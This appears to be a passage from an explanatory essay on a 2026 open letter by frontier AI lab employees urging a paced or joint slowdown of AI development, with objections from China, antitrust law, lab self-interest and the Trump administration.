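OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. By one rough count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. xAI was conspicuously absent. The signatories were a small minority of the workforce, but they included many who decide how the labs train their models.

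OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter does not specify what "pacing" would mean in practice. Leicht asks whether a standard should depend on models' capabilities, on how labs divide their computing power, or on how they split resources between current and new models. The AI Futures Project's options include reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety and requiring a safety case. California already requires safety cases from self-driving car companies.

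Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that better security and oversight wouldn't be enough to control a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the letter's vagueness allowed people to sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was. Vague wording is a reasonable way to gather signatures, but it leaves the signatories with little agreement about when to slow down.

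### Objections to a joint pause

China is the most serious obstacle. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported before a September summit that neither leader seemed interested. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thinks China's position reflects its rivalry with the United States and could change if its own models become dangerous. Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, argues that an agreement could start with just these two countries. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but would not reveal a secret training run.

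Competition law could also hinder a joint pause, because an agreement between rivals to slow down may look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. Hammond suggests an arrangement like the one in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision. Labs could then fund outside evaluators, share incident reports and enforce coordinated delays. This looks workable, but it would need the government's support.

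Critics also suspect the labs of acting in their own interest. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. This objection applies less to the letter, since its signatories work for several rivals, including Meta, and ask the government to get involved rather than leave the labs in charge. But many employees own shares in their companies, and leading labs might still welcome a slowdown that preserved their lead. The government could reduce this concern by setting the rules and choosing the inspectors itself.

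President Trump rejected calls to slow down AI in September. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, while Congress is divided and inactive. Trump softened his tone in November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But later that month he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A binding joint pause therefore seems unlikely while he is in office, unless a much worse incident changes his mind.

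Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that labs shouldn't wait for an agreement. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that the labs are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. The car industry offers only modest support for that last claim, since most companies kept testing after Uber stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause in the same weeks of August 2026, but each had its own incidents to deal with, and neither has yet stopped simply because the other did.
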